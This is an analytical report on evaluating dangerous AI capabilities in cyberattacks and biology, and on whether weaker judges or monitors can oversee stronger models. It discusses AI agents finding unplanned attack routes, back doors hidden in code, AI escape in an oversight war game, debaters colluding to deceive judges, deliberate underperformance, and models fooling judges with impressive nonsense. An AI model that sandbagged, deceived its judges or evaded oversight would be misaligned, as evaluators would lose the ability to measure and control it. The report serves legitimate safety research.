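A model can also fail the whole task because the evaluator stopped it too soon. Suppose each of the 32 steps takes a million tokens. With a budget of 10 million, a model that never made a mistake would run out of tokens after ten steps, and it would seem to have good skills but plan poorly.

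This is close to what happens on AISI's network. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens. Across cyber and software tasks, the number of tokens an agent needs rises roughly in line with the time a person would need. An agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. A fixed budget can therefore be enough for each step but run out before the agent finishes the whole task.

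The size of the effect depends on the model. The length of cyber task that one recent model could complete 80% of the time rose from about 40 minutes with 2.5 million tokens to about four hours with 50 million. Older models gained less, and AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* explains that many of them stopped making progress early because they lost track of their situation, failed to recover from errors or planned badly over long periods. Since November 2025, new models have been able to make use of token budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual.

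Tests of separate steps leave out these skills, which seem to have improved quickly. An evaluator who learned in early 2025 that models did well on separate steps but badly on whole tasks couldn't safely assume the same a year later. Some of the improvement may come from the scaffold, which included a tool that condensed the agents' earlier work so they could keep track of more of it. AISI couldn't precisely separate the scaffold's effect from the model's.

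Extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or trying an exploit. On HealthBench, a set of health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. This is consistent with retries helping only when the agent can detect its failure. A mistake in a laboratory may not show until days later, so the gains from extra tokens on cyber tasks may not carry over to biology.

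### A network with no planned route

AISI's next test, described in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), removed the list of steps. It used a better-defended network whose builders did not deliberately plant any route for an attacker. The agent had to recover the password hash of one administrator account. Both models in the title succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

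Evaluators could not have predicted this result by multiplying scores on separate steps, because nobody had a list of the steps. The agents formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different machines and built their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier networks.

The test also exposed a weakness in the argument about the hardest step. A low score on a step limits performance on the whole task only if there is no way around that step. AISI intended the agents to break into the network's outer machines before reaching the protected ones, but a mistake in the router's settings let an agent disguise its connections as coming from inside the network and skip that stage. An evaluator who had tested the stage separately and found that a model always failed would have been wrong to conclude that the model could not complete the attack.

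These results don't mean that the models could break into any well-defended company. AISI turned off the models' safeguards and one of Windows's security features, and nobody was watching the network or responding to the intrusion. The simulated company also had no cloud services, which is unusual today. So even a test of a whole attack can leave out part of the real task.

### Novices in a laboratory

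Evaluators can't run the whole task in biology, because that would mean making a dangerous pathogen. The closest public test is a randomised trial of a harmless version of the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in a Massachusetts laboratory to attempt it. Half could use the internet, and the other half could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers.

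In the core sequence, participants had to grow human cells, assemble two plasmids and produce a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes into cells. They received goals but no protocols, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each one came from.

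| Measure | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Rate for the core sequence assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Rate for the core sequence that forecasters expected | 27.0% | 12.0% |

The difference in the core sequence is one person and could easily be chance. The forecasters, who included subject experts, expected far more people to finish and the models to more than double the success rate. Their mistake suggests that people who know the parts of a task can be poor at predicting how often somebody will complete it.

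The trial's results are consistent with a weak step limiting success across the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues report that participants did worse than expected, particularly at assembling the plasmids and producing the virus. Suppose only one in ten people who complete the cell task also complete the other two. Raising the success rate on the cell task from 55.3% to 68.8% would then raise the rate for the whole sequence from 5.5% to 6.9%. A trial of this size has almost no chance of detecting such a small change.

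So few people finished that the main result can't rule out a large benefit either. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They therefore combined results from all five tasks in the study and estimated that the models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have made success anywhere from about a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which is another reason for caution.

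The same statistical model gave an estimate of 1.32 for the core sequence, again with a wide interval. The single-task figure shouldn't be multiplied across the three tasks to conclude that the models made the sequence 2.7 times as likely, because each person's results are probably not independent. Somebody who is good at one task is likely to be good at the others.

The clearest sign of a benefit was partial progress. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 smaller steps. The group with language models had a higher completion rate than the other group on every step except the last one of plasmid assembly. The models evidently helped people start and get further, which would matter to an attacker who had more than eight weeks.

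### Why the benchmark scores were higher

Hong and colleagues chose the trial's models for their strong results on biology tests, and note that leading models outperformed experts on benchmarks of protocols, troubleshooting and biological knowledge. One explanation for the gap between benchmark scores and the trial's results is that experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice may not know what to ask or may not recognise a wrong answer. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe.

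The models also often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the plasmid task. Participants with language models submitted their first request for materials sooner than those without them, but were about as likely to request the right ones.

In Liu and colleagues' laboratory check, a robot did better than the novices at one part of this work, using scripts written by o4-mini, a model that was also available in the trial. The tasks were not the same, because the robot received a standard kit and a description of what each well held, while the novices had to choose from 17 DNA fragments. But the contrast suggests that a novice's result depends heavily on the interaction between the person and the model. The trial therefore provides little evidence about what an AI agent could do with laboratory equipment.

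The results are also out of date. Participants used models from mid-2025, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for about the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as an estimate of the worst case.

Ackerman and colleagues criticize biological benchmarks on several grounds that don't depend on the age of the model. The questions often miss the links between parts of a threat. Most benchmarks check whether an answer is right, but not whether an attacker could have found it with a search engine. They also don't distinguish between attackers, so the same score represents the danger from a lone beginner and from a state laboratory.

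They base their own prompts on a breakdown of the threat into categories, elements and tasks, and look for prompts that ordinary search tools can't answer. Experts also estimate how likely a user is to accept each response rather than look elsewhere. This addresses part of the novice's problem, because a convincing wrong answer could waste weeks. But the experts still rate one response at a time, and nobody has to carry out the advice.

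*CyScenarioBench*, a working draft from the AI security company Irregular, similarly argues that isolated cyber tasks miss the uncertainty of a real attack and the way each step depends on others. An attacker who steals the wrong password early may not find out until much later, and a test that supplies the right password can't reproduce that.

### Helping the model past some of the steps

An evaluator can estimate how often a model gets past one step of a long task by comparing how often it completes the whole task with and without the solution to that step. Suppose a model completes the task in 2 of 20 runs on its own and in 10 of 20 when given the solution. Its chance of getting past that step during the full task is then about 0.10 / 0.50, or 0.20.

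This design could help explain why GLM-5.2 stalled. If the model finished the attack once an evaluator supplied the result of the step where it had stopped, it probably lacked one particular skill. If it stalled again a few steps later, on steps it could complete in isolation, poor long-term planning would be a more likely cause. The design also produces evidence about late steps, which a model working alone may rarely reach.

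Many tests already do this to some extent. AISI's networks start after the attacker has gained access, and the "one-day" form of CVE-Bench gives the agent a description of the flaw. In the novice trial, participants received ready-made plasmids for producing the virus, so people whose own plasmids had failed could still attempt that step. So even the four or five people in each group who completed the core sequence had not carried their own work all the way through. They also didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain the materials.

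The more steps an evaluator solves for the model, the less the test measures planning. A supplied solution can reveal the approach as well as the result, which makes the remaining steps easier. It can also be useless to a model that was taking a different approach. The evaluator must also have a solution for each step that might need solving. In biology, those solutions may be the material that dividing the work was meant to avoid.

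The other intermediate design lets an expert help whenever the model gets stuck and measures how much help it needs. For example, the model can propose several next steps and the expert can choose one. A choice among four options provides two bits of information, so three such choices provide six. If only one of the four options would work each time, a model choosing at random would have a 1 in 64 chance of making all three choices correctly.

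That figure probably underestimates what the model could do alone, because the model may rank its own ideas better than chance and may recover from a bad choice. It is easier to interpret a trend in which successive models need less help, provided the expert follows the same rules each time.

The content of the help matters more than the amount. In the robot experiment, the model usually needed to see each error message only once to correct the mistake. Passing on the messages took many words but no knowledge of biology, and a program could have done it. A single word naming the right reagent, however, might supply all the expertise the model lacked. Evaluators should therefore record whether an untrained attacker could have provided each piece of help.

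### Quick tests and slow studies

AI companies use both kinds of evidence. Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports on new models include results from ABC-Bench, which a program grades. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, helped fund the novice trial and had a representative on the trial's advisory board, though the funders had no authority over the design.

A quick test is most useful when a model fails it. If a model has had a good chance to show its ability and still can't do a step that every route requires, the evaluator can reasonably postpone a longer test. If the model passes every quick test, the evaluator needs the longer test to find out whether it can do the whole task.

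More models are now in that position. Every model that Liu and colleagues tested outperformed the median human expert on the ABC-Bench tasks it agreed to do. Without the 2.5-million-token cap, the best models succeed so often on AISI's narrow cyber suite that AISI can't calculate how long a task they can handle. AISI keeps the cap so it can still compare models, and uses the simulated networks to study whole attacks.

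Models change before the results of slow studies come out. The novice trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published it in February 2026. By the end of that month, Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A model's name also may not identify which version the evaluator tested. The two results for Mythos Preview on AISI's network, for example, came from different versions.

AISI is trying to make long tests cheaper by predicting their results from shorter runs. It also wants to find the smallest token budget beyond which more tokens no longer help a model reach harder tasks. This work could reduce the cost of testing whole tasks in cyber, where an agent can run overnight unattended, but it would not shorten an eight-week laboratory study.

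Evaluators need results from both quick and slow tests on the same models to learn how well the quick tests predict the slow ones. AISI has a growing number of these paired results in cyber, and GLM-5.2's results already show that the prediction can fail. Participants in the novice biology trial could switch freely between models from three companies, so the trial can't provide a separate result for any one model.

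## Must the evaluator reason at the level of the model it tests?

Running a whole task shows what a model can do only if the evaluator can tell whether the model succeeded. That is easy when the task is to steal a password hash, but harder when it is to write a plan that has no answer key, because the evaluator has to judge the plan itself. If judging a plan takes the same ability as writing it, weaker models can't evaluate the strongest ones, even with the work carefully divided among them.

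The argument that an evaluator must match its target has three premises:

1. A model with an integrated capability, meaning that it can carry a whole task through, will sometimes succeed in a way nobody foresaw.
2. An evaluator can recognise such a solution only by following it.
3. Following a solution takes about as much reasoning ability as finding it.

### When an evaluator has to follow the solution

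Capable models do find new solutions, but a model can be dangerous without them. The builders of AISI's 32-step network knew the whole route in advance, and a model that reliably guided a beginner through a published method would be a threat. Novelty matters more as models improve. On AISI's later network, which had no planned route, the agents built their own tools. An evaluator that recognises only familiar solutions will therefore probably underestimate the strongest models most.

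An evaluator can recognise a new solution without understanding how it works if the outcome is visible. A program that compares password hashes would credit an unexpected route through a network like any other, and sequencing can confirm the result of a harmless laboratory task. But evaluators can't check a plan for a biological weapon by carrying it out.

Checking an answer can also be much easier than finding one. A sudoku that takes an hour to solve may take only a minute to check. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that models that solved 60–74% of a set of problems were right 76–91% of the time when judging whether an answer was correct. Part of that gap comes from the format, because guessing between "right" and "wrong" succeeds half the time, while guessing a solution almost never does.

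Long plans may not be easier to check than to write. The writer needs to find only one route that works, but the checker has to rule out a fatal mistake at every step. A plan may also depend on a fact that the checker doesn't know and can't work out by reasoning.

### Judging questions that the judge can't answer

If checking took the same ability as solving, a model would judge answers well only on questions it could answer itself. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, tested this with eleven models that marked other models' answers without a key. At first the idea seemed right. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects, Llama 3.1 405B had an F1 score of 89% on questions it could answer and 33% on those it couldn't. (F1 penalises both missed cases and false alarms.)

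Most of that gap came from a bias towards marking answers correct. Individual judges overstated the share of correct answers by 11 to 22 percentage points on average. This bias does little harm on easy questions, where most answers are right, but a lot on hard ones. When the researchers held constant whether the judged answer was right, the correlation between answering a question correctly and judging it correctly was below 0.3 in 25 of 33 cases and never reached 0.5.

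A model's ability to solve a problem poorly predicts how well it will grade answers to that problem, but this doesn't make weak judges safe to use. Even on MMLU-Pro questions that Llama 3.1 405B answered correctly, it scored only about 60% at judging other models' wrong answers. The judges in this study were also stronger than the models they judged, whereas the concern here is judges that are weaker than the models they test.

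Judges' answering ability correlated more strongly with their grading accuracy when each judge answered the question first and used its own answer as the key. The correlation then exceeded 0.5 in 22 of the 33 cases. But on MMLU-Pro, this method improved grading only for judges that could answer more than half of the questions.

A weak judge that uses its own answers as the key can even rank stronger models in the wrong order. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove this for questions with two possible answers in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. Suppose the judge gets 80 of 100 questions right, and two better models get the same 80 right plus some others, for a total of 85 for Model A and 95 for Model B. The judge marks only those extra right answers as wrong, 5 for Model A and 15 for Model B, so it gives Model A 95 and Model B 85.

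The proof assumes that the better models never miss a question the judge gets right, which is only roughly true in practice. But when Llama 3 70B judged the ten models that then scored highest on MMLU, an older set of multiple-choice questions, their order changed a great deal. Llama 3 70B itself answered 79% of those questions correctly.

### Giving a weak judge a strong critic

A weak judge may do better if another model points out what to check. *Confirmation bias* (2025) lists several such methods of scalable oversight, or ways for a weaker system to supervise a stronger one reliably. The best known is debate, in which strong models argue in front of the judge.

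Elasky and colleagues tested a simple version in which a strong model answered a problem and argued for its answer. The same model, acting as a critic, then said whether it agreed and why. A weaker judge read both and marked the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge marked answers after reading only the argument for them. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, so programs could check the verdicts.

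The table gives the gain in macro-F1, which averages the judge's F1 scores for right and wrong answers. A judge that accepts every answer scores poorly on this measure. If 70% of the answers are right, its accuracy is 70% but its macro-F1 is only 41%.

| Strong model and judge | Problems | Strong model solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | 14.0 points |
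| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | 15.7 points |

The changes in the second and third rows could easily be due to chance. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the more reliable figure. Gemini 3 Flash could solve only one puzzle in eight but still gained 14 points, so a judge can benefit without coming close to the target's ability.

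The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked its claims. In a review of correct verdicts, gpt-oss-20B had checked the answer itself 67–82% of the time without a critic, but only 16–31% of the time with one. It tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. This explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairs of models.

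In the three successful pairs, the judge finished within 3 points of the critic's score. A weak judge was enough because the critic was strong, and for a biological-weapons test the critic would need the dangerous knowledge. A copy of the target could serve as the critic without adding another hazardous model to the pipeline. But if the target withholds this knowledge when answering questions, it may also withhold it as a critic.

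The judge also has to be able to check the objection. If a critic names an input that makes a program fail, the judge can trace what happens. But a critic may also claim that a reagent in a laboratory protocol will ruin the sample, and confirming that might take an experiment. Elasky and colleagues did not test tasks like the protocol. On code and puzzles, one critique was enough, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference.

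### When the stronger model is trying to win

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how a gap in ability affects oversight when the stronger model is an opponent. Weaker "guard" models played four games: judging a debate, finding a back door hidden in code, identifying the impostor in the party game Mafia, and stopping an AI from escaping in a text-based war game. Each model received an Elo rating for each role, as chess players do. If the opponent's rating is d points higher than the guard's, the guard's chance of winning is

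P = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins 1 game in 11. The researchers estimated how the ratings in each game depend on general ability, which they measured using Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers.

They also considered oversight in stages, where a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then supervises the next. Every stage has to work, so a chain of two stages that each worked 72% of the time would work 52% of the time. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, their model gives a success rate of 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the back doors and 9.4% for the war game. The rates fall further for stronger systems.

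These numbers don't give the chance of grading a dangerous-capability test correctly. They depend on the assumption that skill at each game rises linearly with general ability between a floor and a ceiling. The Chatbot Arena votes behind them also partly reflect which style people like. The games are artificial too. More capable models were more likely to produce a back door that worked, but no better at hiding one that did.

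The debate result is still relevant because judges became more successful as their general ability rose, while debaters did not. A judge can be weaker than the debaters, but a less able judge will make more mistakes. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge, which would be a particular risk if both debaters were copies of the target model.

### Older models that judge newer ones

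A judge can also estimate a model's ability without deciding whether any answer is right. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tests this for benchmarks that have become too easy. The researchers grouped models into half-years by release date. For each new group, they kept the questions that the three strongest models of the previous half-year had all answered correctly. One of those three then read pairs of correct solutions and judged which came from the more capable model.

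The researchers used comparisons between older models of known ability to convert these choices into a score, and tested how well the score predicted the new models' ability on harder questions. The average squared error was 0.26, compared with 1.37 for a baseline that gave every new model the older models' average. So a typical prediction was off by about half a unit, on a scale where GPT-4o, from 2024, is at −1.4 in mathematics and Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, is at 1.6.

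The method was clearly better than the baseline only in coding and cybersecurity. In coding, it also beat the baseline on six proprietary models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, even though their reasoning was hidden. The error did not grow as the gap between the new and old models widened, which is good evidence that an evaluator doesn't need to match the ability of the model it tests.

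Switching among the three candidate judges changed the error by a median of 0.30, much less than the median gap of 1.09 between the method and the baseline. But 0.30 is as large as the method's average error, so the choice of judge could still affect a close comparison between two models.

Some of the judges' success may only mean that they noticed the new generation was better than the last. The eight coding models from early 2026 had similar published overall abilities, with a variance of about 0.11. An evaluator who gave all eight their true average would have had an error of roughly 0.11, the same as the judges. In late 2025, the variance was about 0.62 and the judges' error was 0.17, so they could tell strong models from weak ones within that generation.

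The method failed badly when a new kind of model appeared. In early 2025, judges from the previous half-year assessed the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In mathematics, the squared error was 6.20 for the five reasoning models and 0.24 for the other three. The judges placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units too low. An evaluator who relied on them would have missed a sudden rise in ability, which is what dangerous-capability evaluations most need to detect.

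In one worked example, the judge preferred a solution to a physics question because it set out its derivation in full. That solution contained a false statement about the sum of two squares, which none of the four verdicts mentioned. This suggests that the judges were responding to signs of ability, which they can evidently recognise without following a solution closely. A model could exploit this by writing impressive nonsense.

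The method also still requires answer keys, which the researchers used to select the correct solutions and to measure the older models on harder questions. The score predicts how a model would do on such questions, but it can't show that a particular plan would work.

Predicting a model's ability from its work in other subjects might reduce the amount of hazardous material an evaluation needs. In one study, records of models' coding and cyber tasks predicted their science ability about as well as their science answers did. An evaluator who has older models' scores in a dangerous subject might therefore be able to estimate a new model's score from harmless coding work, but the study included no hazardous biology.

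### How much expert time a weaker judge can save

Experts can correct a weak judge by grading a small random sample of the same answers. Dorner and colleagues calculate the most that the judge can then add. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's grades and the true grades. With an unlimited number of grades from the judge, each expert grade is worth at most

τ = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

expert grades without the judge. Their main theorem covers a judge that agrees with the true grades no more often than the target answers correctly. In that case ρ² is at most 0.5, so τ is at most 2. If an evaluator needs 1,000 expert grades without the judge, it will still need at least 500 with it.

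The table applies the formula to a judge that gives the right grade to 90% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones.

| Share of target's answers that are right | ρ² | Most that 100 expert grades are worth with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 278 |
| 70% | 0.60 | 249 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 164 |
| 97% | 0.17 | 121 |

The judge is equally accurate in every row, but it becomes less useful as the target improves. When 97% of the target's answers are right, most of those the judge marks wrong are actually right. The calculation is symmetrical, so if only 3% of the answers are right, most of those the judge marks right are actually wrong. It would therefore be a poor tool for finding the first rare successes on a very hard test.

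The theorem assumes that grades are simply right or wrong, that experts grade a random sample, and that the corrected score is unbiased. It also assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the target, the limit rises from 2 to 4. Dorner and colleagues note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than the task, or when there is plenty of data to train a specialist judge. Neither condition holds in hazardous biology when the answers are long plans. In Dorner and colleagues' main experiments, the gain stayed below 2 except when strong models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

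Without a correction, a weak judge tends to underrate the most capable models. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) derives the model accuracy at which a judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out. For a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 15% of wrong ones, that accuracy is 60%. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 82.5%, and one that is right 30% of the time would score 37.5%.

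*When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) argues that a judge's bias can't be estimated from its comparisons alone, however many it makes, without an assumption that settles the result. If stronger models also write longer answers, for example, a preference for length looks the same as a preference for quality. The evaluator needs some trusted grades or an experiment that varies length and quality separately. Adding a second weak judge doesn't solve this. The paper finds that judges have different biases and that treating them as one makes the results worse.

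### Which jobs need matching ability

Besides recognising success, an evaluator has to set the test, draw out the target's best performance and interpret its failures. The table shows when an evaluator weaker than the target can do each job.

| Job | A weaker evaluator can do it when | It becomes difficult when |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the test | The path to harm is known | The threat model omits the path an attacker would take |
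| Drawing out performance | A program can score each attempt | The target underperforms deliberately |
| Recognising success | The outcome is visible or a key covers the answer | The answer is a valid route nobody foresaw, or a persuasive mistake |
| Interpreting failure | The record shows a refusal or a broken tool | The cause is a subtle error in a long plan |

A threat model may omit the path an attacker would actually take. Even an evaluator as capable as the target model would not reliably find that path, because doing so takes knowledge of attackers, suppliers and defences, some of it secret. The target could propose paths for specialists to assess one step at a time. The specialists would still have to recognise a good proposal, but would not have to think of it themselves.

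Overcoming deliberate underperformance doesn't require the evaluator to reason as well as the model either. In the auditing game, training the model on one correct answer was enough to restore the hidden performance, so the evaluator mainly needed access to the model and that answer.

Detecting a persuasive wrong answer takes some ability, but often less than the target has, because an evaluator can reject a plan after finding one fatal flaw. In the three pairs where Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helped, it reduced the rate at which judges accepted wrong answers by 7 to 10 points. But if the critic finds no flaw, the plan may be sound or the critic may be too weak, and the evaluator can't tell which.

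The argument for matching the model's ability is most convincing when the model proposes a valid plan that nobody foresaw and there is no outcome to check. A grader may mark the plan wrong because it differs from the answer key or, without a key, may not know enough to follow it. The evaluator can ask the model to justify each step, which makes the plan easier to follow, or test a harmless version in a laboratory. If the steps can't be checked separately and no harmless version exists, the evaluator needs somebody who can understand the whole plan.

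Interpreting a failed plan raises a similar difficulty. The evaluator has to find the step that went wrong and decide whether the model could have avoided the mistake. Supplying the correct step and letting the model continue would help settle this, but it requires knowledge of the subject, which isn't the same as being able to produce the whole plan.

### Human evaluators don't match the target either

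People already evaluate models that outperform experts on some tasks, as Liu and colleagues did with ABC-Bench. Human evaluators also work in teams. For example, a microbiologist can check the culture conditions in a plan while someone who has studied terrorist groups checks whether such a group could obtain the equipment. If this division of work is acceptable, no single evaluator has to match the model in everything.

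However, this practice is not evidence that evaluators who can't match the model's reasoning reach the right answer. Subject experts were among the forecasters who misjudged the outcome of the novice laboratory trial. A team can also approve every part of a plan but miss a conflict between two parts.

Human teams have advantages that narrow models may lack. A specialist can spend a week on a plan that a model wrote in an hour, run an experiment, or ask a colleague about something that looks odd. A narrow model with restricted access can't ask anyone, and may lack the knowledge to detect anything odd in the first place. Giving narrow models these abilities would improve the evaluation but weaken the restrictions that dividing it was meant to impose.

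A team may also match the tested model collectively even if no member does alone. An evaluator can accept this in a team of people because it can vet them and they can't be copied. A group of models with the same combined knowledge might be able to plan an attack in addition to assessing one, and someone who stole the models could run as many copies as they had computers for.
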